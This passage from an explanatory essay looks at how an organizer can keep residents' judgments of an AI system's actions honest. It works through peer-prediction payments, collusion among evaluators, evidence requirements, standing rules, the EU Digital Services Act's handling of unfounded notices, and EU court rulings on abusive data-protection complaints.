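Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used this approach in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, published in 2012. Respondents who learned that honest answers would increase a donation to charity admitted to more questionable research practices than the others did, especially practices that psychologists considered hard to defend. The incentive mainly had to outweigh embarrassment in that survey, and it might be too weak to outweigh the prospect of a lower heating bill.

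Colluders can defeat both methods. If all nine evaluators agree to report "acceptable" every time, their verdicts always match and they collect the simple bonus every time, compared with 58% of the time if they are honest. An organizer can remove this advantage by subtracting the rate at which evaluators' verdicts match when they judge different actions, so that giving the same answer every time earns nothing. But the colluders can then agree to object on even-numbered dates and approve on odd ones. They would score 50 points (100 minus 50), while honest evaluators would score 8 (58 minus 50).

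A campaign can also make the bonus reward evaluators outside it for lying. In the same example, if more than about 14% of the possible peers always object, an evaluator who thinks the action was acceptable earns more by falsely objecting.

Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested one form of peer prediction in a 2014 online experiment. Participants learned to coordinate on answers that revealed nothing about what they had seen, whereas most participants were consistently truthful without peer-prediction payments. Paying for agreement can therefore make verdicts worse when people otherwise have little reason to lie.

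### Requiring evidence

An organizer can refuse to count some verdicts instead of changing the rewards. In a building, for example, the organizer could count an objection only if it includes the date, the room and a temperature reading. This would make it harder to invent or exaggerate a cold bedroom, and would slow a campaign that relies on form letters.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes this approach to reports of illegal content online. It requires hosting services to make it easy to submit a notice that includes an explanation, the exact location of the content, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith (Council of the European Union, 2022). Notices about certain child sexual abuse offenses don't need a name. When a platform removes content, it must tell the person who posted it why, but it may reveal who sent the notice only where strictly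 necessary.

These exceptions protect people who fear retaliation. Requiring names without protecting them would discourage some false objections, but it would also make frightened tenants more likely to stay silent or fake approval.

Evidence requirements work only for the factual parts of a verdict, such as how cold the bedroom was. They also favor people with time and equipment. A resident too ill to get out of bed may have no temperature reading to submit.

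The DSA is also meant to reward accuracy. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, explains that platforms previously had to treat careful and reckless notices alike, which encouraged people to send more notices instead of better ones. National authorities can now give expert organizations the status of *trusted flagger*, and platforms must handle their notices first. A trusted flagger that sends many inaccurate notices can lose the status.

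In the building, a tenants' association with a record of reporting heating faults accurately could get faster attention. But accuracy is hard to define when the residents' verdicts are the only standard. If majority agreement determined whether an objection was accurate, people with unusual needs would get a bad record for reporting honestly.

### Restricting who may object

A rule of *standing* limits complaints to people an action affects. If only people who slept in the building could object, a rival firm couldn't complain from another city. But the rule would also exclude neighbors who could hear the AI's noisy equipment. The DSA, by contrast, lets any individual or organization submit a notice.

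People can also create standing on purpose. *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a man who subscribed to an optician's newsletter and 13 days later asked what personal data the company held about him. When it refused, he claimed at least €1,000 in compensation. The company said he did this systematically to various firms.

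The court held that even a first request can be abusive if the company proves that the person made it only to create a claim for compensation. A history of many similar requests and claims can count as evidence. By the same reasoning, the building could reject someone's objection if it could prove that they opened a window to make the bedroom cold.

### When may an authority stop listening?

The strongest institutional response to a campaign is to stop processing its members' reports. Article 23 of the DSA requires online platforms to warn people who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" notices, and then to stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. The same rule applies to complaints, which are appeals against a platform's decisions. The platform must consider how many unfounded submissions a person has made, what share of their submissions were unfounded, how serious the misuse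 is and, where possible, what the person intended.

Considering the share of unfounded notices as well as their number protects people who often complain with good reason. Twenty unfounded notices out of 1,000 is a much better record than 20 out of 21. Husovec adds that platforms may not limit everyone's notices or make filing them burdensome just to reduce their own workload.

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms suspended people 438 times for unfounded notices (reports of other users' content) and 1,654,304 times for unfounded complaints. YouTube accounted for about 92% of the suspensions over complaints. The platforms therefore hardly ever suspended people over notices, which are the closest equivalent to objecting to an AI's action.

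Over the same period, platforms that disclosed the results reversed their decisions, fully or partly, in 39.1% of complaints. YouTube reversed only 9.6%. These figures show that complaints are often justified, though not how many of the suspended people had a good case. A platform that suspends complainers has a reason to be too strict, because it is judging people who say that the platform itself made a mistake.

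EU data protection law raises the same issue for public authorities. The CJEU's *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025) concerned a man who had filed 77 similar complaints with Austria's data protection authority in about 20 months. The authority refused to act on one of them because it considered the number excessive.

The court ruled that the number of complaints alone is not enough, and that the authority must prove an abusive intention. Someone may file many complaints because many companies have ignored their requests. The authority also cannot refuse a complaint because the person takes up much more of its time than others do, since governments must give it enough resources. If it proves abuse, it may charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act, but it must justify its choice.

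This standard fits the frequent noise complainer, who may be accurately reporting every loud flight. But intentions are hard to prove, so courts may rely on rough signs. According to CEE Legal Matters' *Abuse of Data Protection Rights* (2025), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court then listed situations that suggest an abusive intention, including complaining for publicity or out of hostility and repeating a complaint that has already failed.

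The article, by a lawyer at Schoenherr, argues that a general wish to oppose a particular company or a widespread practice should also count as an improper motive. That would put sincere campaigners at risk. For example, a resident might object to every cold night because they think the AI treats ill people unfairly. They oppose the heating policy and may want publicity, but their verdicts are all honest.

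Even a fairly accurate test for abuse can silence more honest people than abusers. Suppose 1,000 people in a district complain frequently, 50 of them in bad faith. A test that catches 80% of the abusers and wrongly flags 10% of the others would stop 40 abusers and 95 sincere complainers. Losing a few honest objections rarely changes the verdict under majority rule, but it can under a veto, where one of them may have been the only objection.

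Fees carry a similar risk. A fee of 5 would stop a resident with an honest complaint about a loss of 2, but not an employee whose firm stands to gain 1,000. It would also make the volunteer's dilemma worse. If eight residents all think an action was wrong, raising the cost of objecting from a quarter to half of what each would gain from a "bad" verdict increases the chance that nobody objects from 21% to 45%. Refunding the fee whenever the majority agrees with an objection would help objectors in the majority but not an outvoted minority. By contrast, under the DSA, someone who takes a dispute to an independent settlement body and loses doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless the body finds that they manifestly acted in bad faith.

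Counting each person once per action stops repeat filing from changing a verdict, and the organizer doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. But the organizer then has to know who is filing, so it must also convince frightened residents that the landlord will never learn who filed.
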